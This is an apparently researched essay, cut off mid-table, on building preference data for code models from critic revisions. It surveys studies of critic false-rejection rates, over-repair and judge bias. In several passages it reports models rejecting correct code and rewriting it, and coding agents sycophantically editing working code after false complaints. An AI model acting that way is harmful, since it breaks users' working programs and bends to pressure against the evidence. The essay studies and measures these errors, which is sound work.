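Revisions clearly beat fresh answers when the loss compared chosen and rejected answers. In both datasets, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers and the rejected answers were Llama's drafts, so the difference must come from how the chosen answers relate to the drafts. Llama improved when it imitated the fresh answers, and this worked better than imitating revisions, which raised the best August score by only 2.70. The fresh answers did harm only when the loss compared them with the drafts, as one would expect if the loss also rewards irrelevant differences between independently written answers. In the SEG-OPD experiment on code, a teacher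 that saw the student's sentence likewise produced much more useful replacements than one that didn't.

The probabilities that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked during training looked very similar for revisions and fresh answers. A developer who watched only those probabilities would not have noticed that one dataset was improving the model and the other was damaging it.

The advantage of revisions over the model's own judged samples is much less certain. With APO-zero, training on revisions scored 3 points higher on the June questions and 0.6 points higher on the August ones. With DPO, it scored 3.45 points lower in June and about the same in August. The choice of loss mattered at least as much as the data, since with APO-down, which lowers the probability of the revisions as well as the drafts, the best June checkpoint scored 1.05 points below the starting model.

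A score near 45% on the 988 June questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and picking the best of 18 checkpoints on the same questions inflates the score, so the means are a fairer guide. With the best loss for each dataset, the mean for revisions was 1.3 points higher than the mean for the judged samples in both versions. The lead is consistent but small, and it comes from a single base model.

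Training on judged samples raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.63 points, compared with 5.08 for revisions. In this benchmark, a language model compares answers and a formula corrects for their length. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give more weight to MixEval-Hard because its questions have known answers. They also doubt that the length correction works for a model whose answers are always longer than the baseline's.

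The scores by subject are another reason for caution. On the 267 trivia questions in the June version, Llama's score rose from 34.3% to 49.2% after training on revisions, which accounts for about 4 of the 7.65 points gained. Training on revisions of 29,000 unrelated answers is unlikely to have taught Llama that many facts, so it probably changed how Llama answered such questions. Llama's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. Only two of the June version's 988 questions were programming tasks, and Llama failed them before training and after training on each dataset.

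### Pairs from two weak models

GPT-4 Turbo was far stronger than the model it helped to train. Geng and colleagues tested whether preference training needs such a strong model. They started from Tülu 3, an open recipe for training assistants. It collects answers from many models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and uses GPT-4o to score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept only the prompts and the 8B model being trained. A small model wrote every chosen answer, a smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected answer, and no judge scored them.

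The table shows an average of eleven benchmarks and the two of them that test code, in percent.

| Training data | Average | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | 57.2 | 86.2 | 79.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 | 83.7 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 | 84.7 | 81.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 81.7 |
| The same Qwen answers, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 | 85.7 | 80.8 |
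| Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 | 84.7 | 80.8 |

Training on pairs in which a 3B model's answer is preferred to a 1.5B model's did as well on average as training on the full Tülu 3 data. GPT-4o agreed with these size-based labels on 80.5% of the pairs, and using GPT-4o's labels instead made little difference. Training therefore worked even though GPT-4o judged about a fifth of the pairs to be inverted. Critic-Evol uses a similar shortcut by always preferring the revision.

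Geng and colleagues then made a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen models, with up to 72B parameters, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Better chosen answers helped until they roughly matched the level of the model being trained. Beyond that, they added little under DPO but still helped under SFT.

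If the same holds for revisions, the critic's revisions need to be at least about as good as the generator's own work and clearly better than the drafts. A critic about as good as the generator could manage this if the drafts came from a much weaker model, so the choice of draft model matters as much as the choice of critic. Geng and colleagues found that training the 8B student to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse, and the probability of both answers fell during training. They suspect that the student was learning to avoid answers better than its own.

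A stronger critic is still worth using if the generator will be trained to imitate the revisions, either through SFT or through a loss with an SFT term. It may also be necessary for small edits, because a revision that changes one line is an improvement only if that line is right, while a fresh answer from a better model can improve on every part of a weaker one.

The experiment is less informative about code than its averages suggest. None of the datasets changed the coding scores by more than about 2.5 points, and HumanEval scores fell with all of them, including the data that relied on GPT-4o. The best "weak" teacher, Qwen 2.5 3B, wasn't weak at programming, since it scored 90.5% on HumanEval, higher than the model it was teaching. When the same Qwen pairs were used to train OLMo 2 7B instead, its score rose from 70.0% to 72.6% on HumanEval and from 63.8% to 66.6% on HumanEval+. But Qwen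 was much better at programming than OLMo, so the gain doesn't show that weak critics are enough for code.

### One pair of models or many

Preference data made by one strong and one weak model can be worse for training than data with answers from many models, and its average quality doesn't reveal this. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, took the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which an LLM judge had ranked answers from many models, and regenerated all the answers with one larger and one smaller model. They trained six other models, with 1.5B to 8B parameters, on each version. All six improved on average with the original data. When Qwen3 4B's answers were preferred to Qwen3 0.6B's, three got worse and the other three either stayed level or ended up far behind the same models trained on the original data. Other fixed pairs,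 including a pair of OLMo 2 models and a pair of Gemma 2 models, did only slightly better.

They explain this by surface features that identify the author. Suppose the stronger model's answers have some feature with probability $p_c$ and the weaker model's with probability $p_r$. Someone who sees only this feature, and guesses when it doesn't distinguish the answers, picks the chosen answer with accuracy

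$$A = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose the stronger model adds usage examples to 90% of its programs and the weaker one to 30%. Always choosing the program with examples, and choosing at random when both or neither have them, would then identify the stronger model's program 80% of the time. The model in training can therefore lower its loss a lot by learning to add examples, whether or not they make the programs better. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the error is systematic.

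The formula assumes that the two models write independently, but a critic starts from the other model's draft. Suppose the critic leaves the feature unchanged in a share $k$ of the drafts and follows its own habit in the rest. The gap then shrinks to $(1-k)$ times its former size. With $k$ at 0.75, the accuracy in the example falls from 80% to 57.5%. This may be one reason why CLAIR's revisions worked and GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers did not. But the gap shrinks only for features that the critic tends to leave alone. If the critic shortens nearly every program, $k$ is close to zero for length, and the gap stays at nearly its full size.

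Critic-Evol used one draft model and one critic throughout, so this weakness could affect it. Using several of each might help. Curci and colleagues found that adding generating models recovered part of the lost performance for most of the models they trained, even without a judge, but they did not test this with critics.

Curci and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who succeeded with fixed pairs on two models. Curci and colleagues trained mostly smaller or older models, on about 128,000 pairs, and used a version of DPO that corrects for length. The original data, unlike theirs, also used a judge, so the number of models isn't the only possible cause of the gap.

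Training settings can matter as well. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that size-based pairs and GPT-judged pairs improved different skills and worked best together, and that training for too long reduced performance. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using Olmo 3's pairs to train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. In these pairs, Qwen3 32B's reasoning is preferred to Qwen3 0.6B's. Accuracy at first fell below that of the SFT model, but the pairs helped once the team switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the experts.

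### Revisions and test-checked samples

For code, the obvious alternative to revision is to sample several programs and use tests to choose between them. Wu and colleagues' IterPref project includes one comparison of the two methods, with GPT-4o as both draft model and critic. Only 36.7% of GPT-4o's first drafts passed the tests it had written. After five rounds of revision, 67.5% passed, so GPT-4o had fixed just under half of the failures, even though it could see the test results. Critic-Evol would have kept the revisions that still failed and marked them as chosen. Some of them may have been correct, because GPT-4o's tests could also be wrong.

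The comparison pairs were built following Code-Optimise, an earlier test-based method, from 100 programs that GPT-4o wrote for each task. Both sets of pairs were therefore based on test results. The ordinary loss in the table is DPO for the first two models and DPO with an SFT term for the other two. The masked loss excludes the draft lines that the revision kept. Scores are percentages averaged over nine benchmark results.

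| Model | Before training | Samples, ordinary loss | Revisions, ordinary loss | Revisions, masked loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 45.5 | 44.8 | 45.5 | 48.8 |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 49.3 | 47.6 | 47.0 | 52.5 |
| StarCoder2 15B | – | 34.9 | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 43.9 | 48.9 | 42.7 | 56.3 |

Sampled pairs did better than revisions for three of the four models when both used the ordinary loss, but revisions with the masked loss did better than sampled pairs with the ordinary loss for all four. This supports combining revisions with masking, but it doesn't show how much each contributes, because Wu and colleagues report no results for the masked loss on sampled pairs. Two independently sampled programs share fewer lines than a draft and its revision, so there would be less to mask, but the loss would also give more weight to imitating the chosen program. Wu and colleagues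 also don't state whether both datasets used the same tasks.

SFT on the revisions alone accounts for much of the gain. On HumanEval, MBPP and their stricter versions, SFT on the tested revisions raised CodeQwen1.5's average from 77.7 to 80.8, and the masked comparison raised it to 82.2. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the figures were 63.6, 80.4 and 81.9. Qwen2.5-Coder had no prior instruction training, which probably explains its large jump. The rejected drafts added only about 1.5 points for each model. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* argues on theoretical grounds that SFT suits correctness better than DPO does, because a program that passes a full set of tests is already the best possible answer. A critic without tests can't guarantee that its revisions are correct in this sense.

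Nechnech and colleagues later retrained models on the 59,000 IterPref pairs with the masked loss and compared the results with ordinary DPO on pairs of each model's own outputs. To produce those pairs, the model filled in the functions of a program outline eight times, and the tests supplied with the task separated successes from failures. The table shows averages across their seven benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Own samples, DPO | GPT-4o's revisions, masked loss |
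|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 40.8 | 41.2 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51.1 | 51.8 | 51.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 49.6 | 50.1 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.0 |

Training on the models' own samples gave better results than training on revisions in all four cases, with about 5,000 pairs at most. The first three differences are less than a point, and only the last is large enough to take seriously. The comparison may also be unfair to revisions. Wu and colleagues updated all of a model's weights with a learning rate of 0.00001, while Nechnech and colleagues trained a small set of added weights at one twentieth of that rate, the same rate they had used for their own pairs. That could explain why revisions helped a 7B DeepSeek model in one study and slightly hurt a 6.7B one in the other, though the tasks also differed.

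Wu and colleagues present revision as the more efficient method because it took about ten calls to GPT-4o per task instead of 100 samples. Eight samples from a 3B model take far less compute than either. Nechnech and colleagues sampled from that model for the whole dataset in about 11 hours of GPU time, although they also relied on existing reference solutions and tests. The case for using a critic is therefore weak when a task comes with good tests. Revision is more useful on tasks that the generator almost never solves, because sampling rarely produces a passing program to use as the preferred answer.

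### Whose answer should be the chosen one

Many developers prefer on-policy pairs, which *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines as pairs generated by the model being trained or a recent version of it. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) builds a separate dataset from each code model's own samples, on the grounds that models learn more efficiently from text like their own. A critic's revision is only partly on-policy, because the critic wrote the changes even if the generator wrote the draft.

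The direct evidence is mixed. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a study of general chat, a Mistral base model improved more with pairs from the much larger Qwen2.5 72B than with its own. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, which were already instruction-tuned, improved more with their own pairs. This is probably because a base model has more to gain from better answers, while an instruction-tuned model loses more by moving towards another model's style.

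In a closer test on code, Nechnech and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on its own attempts and, separately, on Qwen2.5-Coder 3B's attempts at the same tasks. Both versions used KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. The model's own attempts gave better results on LiveCodeBench (12.7% vs. 11.2%) and on the hard part of BigCodeBench (12.2% vs. 11.5%), though the latter difference amounts to one task out of 148. The other model's attempts gave better results on HumanEval (80.5% vs. 79.3%). The averages over all seven benchmarks were almost identical, at 50.1% and 50.0%.

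The generator's own unrevised answers can also serve as the chosen ones. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, and its HumanEval+ score from 81.6 to 82.2. When they reversed the labels, the scores fell to 63.2 and 80.5. Training the model only to imitate its own answers lowered its HumanEval+ score to 78.0. The gains from preferring its own answers are small, but those answers cost almost nothing to generate and can't directly pass on another model's habits.

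Revisions by another model carry those habits. In the CLAIR data, Llama assigned a high probability to its own drafts and a low one to GPT-4 Turbo's revisions, much as it did to GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers. A revision can evidently keep most of a draft's content without reading like the draft model's own writing. Training narrowed the difference, but at the end Llama still assigned the drafts a higher probability than the revisions.

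## Critics tested on code of known correctness

A revision in another model's style can still be worth learning from if the draft needed revising and the new version works. Nobody checked either condition for the Critic-Evol pairs. Several researchers have checked them for other critics by giving language models programs already known to be correct or incorrect.

Critics were already known to report nonexistent bugs before Critic-Evol. Earlier in 2024, OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT to find bugs in model-written code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's finding that trained critics caught more bugs than unaided people did but also reported some that didn't exist. CriticGPT wrote its comments for human reviewers, who could ignore a false alarm, whereas in critic-and-revise data the false alarm becomes a training pair.

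### Judging, explaining and fixing

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested five models on more than 700 Python tasks from the benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, with one correct and one faulty program for each task. They gave the models the task description and one program at a time, without tests. The first prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement. The second also asked for a short explanation. The third asked for a verdict and, if it was no, an explanation followed by corrected code.

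The third prompt is closest to Critic-Evol's but covers only the requirement, whereas Critic-Evol's also invites rewrites for speed or brevity. The table shows HumanEval error rates in percent.

| Model | Correct code rejected: judge | Judge, explain | Judge, explain, fix | Faulty code accepted: judge | Judge, explain | Judge, explain, fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
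| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 17.1 | 6.7 | 6.1 |

On all three benchmarks, every model rejected more correct code with the third prompt than with the first. Most also accepted less faulty code, so the longer prompt made them stricter but no better at telling correct code from faulty code. GPT-4o was the most extreme case. On MBPP, it rejected 184 correct programs with the first prompt and 451 (87.9% of the correct programs) with the third, while the number of faulty programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none.

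Asking only for an explanation had mixed effects. Mistral Small rejected correct code less often on all three benchmarks but accepted faulty code more often on two. Also asking for a fix raised false rejections for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, which already rejected about 90% of correct programs when asked only to explain.

The models gave their verdict before writing any explanation or fix, so the change in verdicts must have come from the wording of the request rather than the work of repairing the code. Jin and Chen suggest that mentioning fixes in a prompt biases a model towards finding faults. They used only one wording for each prompt, so other wordings could give different rates.

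They also sorted 4,190 explanations models gave for rejecting correct code. In 48.2% the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without a checkable counterexample. In 14.1% it invented a requirement, in 13.2% it reported a boundary error that wasn't there, and in 11.7% it misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare, though Critic-Evol's prompt would probably produce more of them.

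Some of these rejections may be defensible. Jin and Chen point out that the benchmark's solution can reflect just one of several reasonable readings of a task. This probably affects MBPP most, because its descriptions are very short, so the HumanEval rates are safer to use.

When models correctly rejected faulty code, their explanations described the visible symptom in more than 90% of cases but identified the right type of bug in only 38% to 75%, depending on the model and benchmark. In one example, a function that counts digits stops its loop when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model predicted the function's wrong results but attributed them to missing logic, although the only fault was one wrong value. Critic-Evol's criteria are broad enough that many such misdiagnoses would still fall under the right criterion, since a wrong value and a missing step both concern correctness.

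### How many flagged drafts are correct

A false-rejection rate is a share of correct programs. A developer building a dataset needs a different figure, the share of flagged drafts that were correct all along. If $q$ is the share of drafts that are correct, $f$ the false-rejection rate and $a$ the false-acceptance rate, that figure is

$$\frac{q f}{q f + (1-q)(1-a)}$$

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 drafts are correct and that each critic flags drafts at its HumanEval rates for the third prompt. Claude 4.5 Sonnet would flag 216 of the correct drafts and 398 of the 400 faulty ones, so 35% of its flagged drafts would be correct. GPT-4o would flag 439 correct drafts and all 400 faulty ones, so 52% of its flagged drafts would be correct.

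| Critic | 40% of drafts correct | 60% correct | 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, asked only to judge | 15% | 29% | 52% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, asked to judge, explain and fix | 19% | 35% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge, explain and fix | 33% | 52% | 75% |

The problem gets worse as the drafts improve, because critics have fewer real faults to find and more correct programs to reject by mistake. This supports Liu and colleagues' advice to use a fairly weak draft model.

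The rates are uncertain. When Jin and Chen ran the third prompt again as the baseline for a later experiment, Claude rejected 46.0% of the correct HumanEval programs, up from 36.0% in the first run. That change alone would raise Claude's share in the middle column from 35% to 41%.

The formula also shows that we can infer little from the fact that Critic-Evol's critic sent back 82.1% of drafts. A critic with GPT-4o's rates would send back that many if 67% of the drafts were correct, and 60% of the returned drafts would then be correct. If the critic had Claude's rates instead, the same share sent back would mean that 27% of all drafts and 12% of the returned ones were correct.

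### Newer critics

As of late 2026, the best models make far fewer of these errors on at least one kind of code. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of correct and faulty modules in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The models were given one module at a time and had to judge it without running or rewriting it.

| Reviewer | Correct modules rejected | Faulty modules accepted | Correct share of flagged drafts, if 60% are correct |
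|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% | 46% |

The first two columns of figures are Mahmud's, and the last applies the formula above. Across all 12 models, reviewers rejected correct modules 325 times and missed faulty ones 59 times. Error rates vary widely between critics, and a newer or larger model isn't always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 11.4% of correct modules, six times as many as the smaller Haiku 5.5. Llama 3.3 70B, which is the same size as the Critic-Evol critic and from the same family, was the least accurate reviewer of the 12. It flagged 74% of the faulty modules but gave the right reason for only 41%.

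Mahmud also found that asking for the reason before the verdict, instead of after it as in the default format, raised the accuracy of three weaker reviewers by 8 points on average. Telling them to trace the code step by step after giving the verdict didn't help. With both changes, accuracy rose by 11 to 16 points, mostly because the models rejected correct code less often. The order may explain why explanations helped so little in Jin and Chen's experiment, where they always came after the verdict.

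Critic-Evol's prompt has the critic reflect before deciding whether to revise, which is the better order. But the critic reflects on the draft's weaknesses, whereas Mahmud asked for a neutral trace of what the code does, so the benefit of this order may not carry over.

Asking the same critic several times does not fix its mistakes. Mahmud asked each of three models for five answers per case and took the majority verdict, but accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. All five answers agreed in 93% to 94% of cases, so the mistakes were systematic.

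Low false-acceptance rates can be misleading, because many of the benchmarks use deliberately inserted bugs. Mahmud had 42 designs with both an inserted bug and a real one written by a language model. In 504 judgments of each kind, the 12 models missed the real bug 28 times and the inserted one 9 times. An earlier paper, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), tested eight older models as judges of Java and Python functions, most of which the same models had written. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, yet it accepted half of the wrong functions. Critic-Evol's drafts are also model-written. If Claude 4.5 Sonnet had accepted half of the faulty drafts in the example above, correct drafts would have made up 52% of those it flagged instead of 35%.

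Subtle bugs are even harder for critics to catch. Dong had Claude Haiku 4.5 write solutions to HumanEval and MBPP tasks and kept those that passed a basic set of tests. A larger hidden set then identified 110 faulty solutions and 910 correct ones. GPT-5.6 Terra read all the faulty solutions and a sample of 150 correct ones, without seeing the hidden tests. On average, it flagged 10.7% of the faulty solutions in a single reading. Over eight readings, it flagged 30.0% of the faulty solutions at least once, but also 16.0% of the correct ones. At those rates, it would flag 33 of the 110 faulty solutions and about 146 of the 910 correct ones, so about four out of five flags would be wrong. A critic would therefore be of little use on drafts that had already passed some tests.

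The auditor's misses are partly due to unclear task descriptions. For 44 of 57 faulty solutions that three different auditors had all missed, two AI raters agreed that the task description didn't settle which output the hidden tests expected.

Dong's results also show how much a critic's strictness depends on its instructions. Adding a sentence that told the auditor to look for what the visible tests didn't cover raised the share of faulty solutions caught in eight readings from 30.0% to 60.9%, but it also raised the share of correct solutions flagged from 16.0% to 36.7%. In a separate experiment on scientific code, the auditor at first flagged 68.7% of correct programs, sometimes because a program solved only one step of a larger problem. When Dong rewrote the task to ask for just that step, the share fell to 36.0%. Developers should therefore measure a critic's error rates with the exact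 prompt that will produce the data.

### What the rewrite does to working code

A false rejection produces an inverted pair only if the rewrite breaks the code. If both versions work, a preference model can learn only the critic's style from the pair, and it may treat that style as a sign of correctness because correctness is recorded as the criterion. Jin and Chen do not report how often the proposed fixes broke correct programs.

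*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with two recent models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 116 medium and hard contest problems. One model wrote a program, and a reviewer looked for bugs and inefficiencies without running anything, then returned either the original or a revised version. This is very close to critic-and-revise, except that the researchers ran hidden tests on both versions. The last column of the table shows what would happen if a developer turned the results into training pairs and always marked the reviewer's version as better.

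| Draft model | Reviewer | Faulty drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Inverted, where exactly one version works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 81% |

The results depend as much on the drafts as on the reviewer. Claude broke a smaller share of its own correct drafts than of GPT-5.5's, but it had only ten faulty drafts of its own to fix, so it broke as many drafts as it fixed. When the weaker model reviewed the stronger one's drafts, four fifths of the informative pairs would have been inverted. The counts are small and come from a single run, so the percentages could easily change, but the first row, with a weaker draft model and a stronger critic as in Critic-Evol, is clearly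 better than the last.

Claude's revisions of GPT-5.5's drafts solved 104 problems, while Claude working alone solved 106, so seeing a draft evidently didn't help it reach a correct program. The reason to revise a draft instead of writing a fresh answer is therefore that a revision differs less from the draft.

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested how coding agents based on Google's Gemini models responded when simulated users said that working code was wrong, without naming a case that failed. On one benchmark, the agents edited their files after 56% to 80% of these complaints, but far fewer edits did damage. Gemini 3.8 Flash broke the requirement in question after 5.0% of the complaints, and Gemini 4.0 Argon after 7.9%. The rates were higher when the complaint came after an agent had submitted its finished work. In that setting,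 four smaller Gemini models broke the requirement in 9% to 21% of cases.

A critic revising a draft after its own mistaken complaint is in a similar position. Suppose that 60% of drafts are correct and that the critic breaks 15% of the correct drafts it flags, which is about the middle of that last range. About 5% of all pairs would then be inverted, with a broken revision preferred to a correct draft, at Claude 4.5 Sonnet's false-rejection rates, and 8% at GPT-4o's. Another 30% and 44%, respectively, would compare two working programs. On these assumptions, false rejections would mostly add pairs that reflect the critic's taste, and fewer that reward broken code.

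To reduce unneeded edits, Bui had the agent write down what it had checked, and how sure it was, before it read the complaint. Unneeded edits then fell to between 23% and 50%. Writing the same record after the complaint helped much less. A developer could try something similar by having the critic list what the draft gets right before it looks for weaknesses.

Rewrites can also go too far when the code is faulty. Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*, had GPT-4o try to repair 200 real bugs in Java and Python projects and examined 59 of the failed attempts. They attributed 7 of these (11.86%) to over-repair, in which the model changed correct code when a small fix would have been enough. Because this is a share of the sampled failures and not of all repairs, it is weak evidence of how often over-repair happens.

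In one of these cases, a program read position messages from a device and needed a single check that enough data was left. GPT-4o added six checks in four places. When a message was cut short, one of them made the program skip the device's clock reading and then interpret part of the clock data as a status code. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes this as a recurring repair error, in which a model fixes the right place but adds conditions that the developer's fix doesn't need.

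Training can reduce over-editing. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang et al., 2026) inserted bugs into programs and used reinforcement learning to reward repairs that were both correct and small. This improved a combined score for correctness and small edits by up to 31.4%. A critic trained this way should produce cleaner preference pairs, though it would still have to identify which drafts need repair.

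### Running both versions

Jin and Chen address false rejections by using the critic's fix as evidence. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, their filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. If the original passes, the filter overturns the rejection, whether or not the fix also passes. If only the fix passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the model gets up to two more attempts, with the failed tests as guidance.

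The table shows the average error rates of the five models, in percent, with the third prompt.

| Benchmark | Correct code rejected, before | After | Faulty code accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8 | 16.3 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| MBPP | 69.0 | 28.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| QuixBugs | 51.0 | 24.0 | 14.5 | 16.5 |

The filter removed between 53% and 70% of the false rejections but accepted slightly more of the faulty code. In the example where 60% of drafts are correct, a filter performing as it did on HumanEval would reduce the share of flagged drafts that are correct from 41% to 12% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 51% to 26% for GPT-4o.

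However, the filter uses the benchmark's own tests, which the correct programs should all pass. A developer who has such tests could run them on the drafts and avoid nearly all false rejections without a critic. The filter still leaves many false rejections, probably because some of GPT-4o's extra tests expect the wrong output. A developer who uses a critic because no tests exist would have only the generated tests, and Jin and Chen don't report results with those alone. The filter also worked less well on QuixBugs, whose tests are often shallow.

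For training data, the same two runs could do more than correct a verdict, since they show what to do with each pair:

| Draft | Revision | What a developer could do with the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Keep it only as a pair about style or speed, with a matching criterion |
| Passes | Fails | Discard it, or swap the labels so that the draft becomes the chosen answer |
| Fails | Passes | Keep it as a pair about correctness |
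| Fails | Fails | Discard it, or ask for another revision |

The second row is especially useful because a swapped pair would show the model a plausible but harmful edit next to the code it damaged. Nobody appears to have trained on such pairs from a critic, but Paul and colleagues made similar pairs by inserting bugs into existing answers.

Passing the tests doesn't prove that a revision is right. In Ho and colleagues' best setup, GPT-4o's patches passed every test for 107 of the 200 bugs, but the researchers judged only 39 of them correct. In one case, GPT-4o deleted a block of code that needed two small corrections, and the tests still passed because they never ran that block. The over-repaired program with six checks also passed its tests. These bugs were in large projects, and tests for short exercises usually cover more of the code, but some faulty revisions are still likely to pass.

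Where no tests exist, a developer could ask the critic for a specific input on which the draft fails and run the draft on it. Dong tried a version of this on 20 correct solutions that the auditor had flagged. A model extracted the inputs mentioned in the auditor's complaints, and Dong ran each solution and the benchmark's reference solution on them. For nine solutions, the complaints yielded no input that could be run. Another nine matched the reference on every input, and the other two differed from it on at least one. Discarding complaints without a usable input would therefore have removed nearly half of these flags with very little effort. The rest are harder to settle without a reference solution, because the developer would have to rely on the critic for the correct output.

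## Tests that isolate style

A pair in which both programs work can still teach a generator good style. Clear names, short functions and a comment on a strange formula make code easier to maintain, so a developer may well want a generator that writes this way. But a judge should not treat these features as evidence that the code works, because deleting a comment or consistently renaming a variable doesn't change the program's behaviour.

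Whether a surface feature is useful or misleading depends on the criterion used to judge the code. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which descriptive names helped human programmers find bugs faster, while misleading cues gave them a false first impression of the code. Researchers can measure the effect on a language model by changing one surface feature of the code without changing its behaviour, then checking whether the model's verdict changes.

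### Comments in the CodeFavor data

Liu and colleagues normally removed comments from both the Critic-Evol pairs and the programs in their correctness, efficiency and security tests. To check this choice, they trained two single-letter models on revisions and commits together, with and without comments in the training and test code.

| Model | Comments in training | Comments in test | Correctness | Efficiency | Security | Average |
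|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | No | No | 63.0 | 68.8 | 95.2 | 75.7 |
| | No | Yes | 59.1 | 69.3 | 95.7 | 74.8 |
| | Yes | Yes | 52.1 | 64.5 | 94.7 | 70.4 |
| | Yes | No | 55.8 | 57.4 | 94.2 | 69.1 |
| Mistral 7B | No | No | 59.5 | 69.3 | 91.8 | 73.5 |
| | No | Yes | 53.3 | 67.6 | 90.3 | 70.4 |
| | Yes | Yes | 60.5 | 67.6 | 79.2 | 69.1 |
| | Yes | No | 63.2 | 60.2 | 80.2 | 67.9 |

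Keeping the comments throughout lowered the average from 75.7 to 70.4 for Mistral Nemo and from 73.5 to 69.1 for Mistral 7B. Liu and colleagues suggest that language models favour their own kind of writing and that good-looking comments accompany faulty code. If so, the loss should be mainly in correctness. Mistral Nemo's correctness score did fall by 11 points to 52.1, about its level before training. But Mistral 7B's correctness score rose by a point, and nearly all of its loss came from security, which fell to about its untrained level. Misleading comments in the test programs can't explain the drop in security, because the score was almost as low when the test programs had no comments.

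The explanation is better supported by comparisons where only the test programs differ. In all four, the correctness score was about 3 to 6 points lower when the programs had comments. With 660 pairs and one training run per setting, any one of these differences could be chance, but all four are in the same direction. Training on commented code had inconsistent effects. When the test programs had no comments, it lowered Mistral Nemo's correctness score by 7 points and raised Mistral 7B's by nearly 4.

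Even the consistent part has another possible cause, because only the wrong answers in these correctness pairs are machine-written. If they contain more comments than the reference solutions, which seems likely, a preference for commented code would also lower the score, even if the content of the comments had no effect.

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a different benchmark, gives some support for keeping comments. In it, 12 existing judges chose between a right and a wrong solution to contest problems. Removing the comments lowered average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.3%, and only two judges improved. The judges did best, at 71.4%, when they also saw any explanation the model had written around its code. Language models wrote both answers in every pair, so having comments was a weaker clue to which answer was right. A comment can also help a judge by stating what a piece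 of code is supposed to do.

### Judges and cosmetic changes

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*. For each of five programming languages, they took one correct and one faulty human solution to each of 200 beginner contest problems and removed all comments. They then made six kinds of change that did not affect the programs' behaviour and asked six models whether each program was correct. The table shows the percentage of Python programs that two of the models judged correct.

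| Change | GPT-4o, correct code | GPT-4o, faulty code | Llama 3.1 70B, correct code | Llama 3.1 70B, faulty code |
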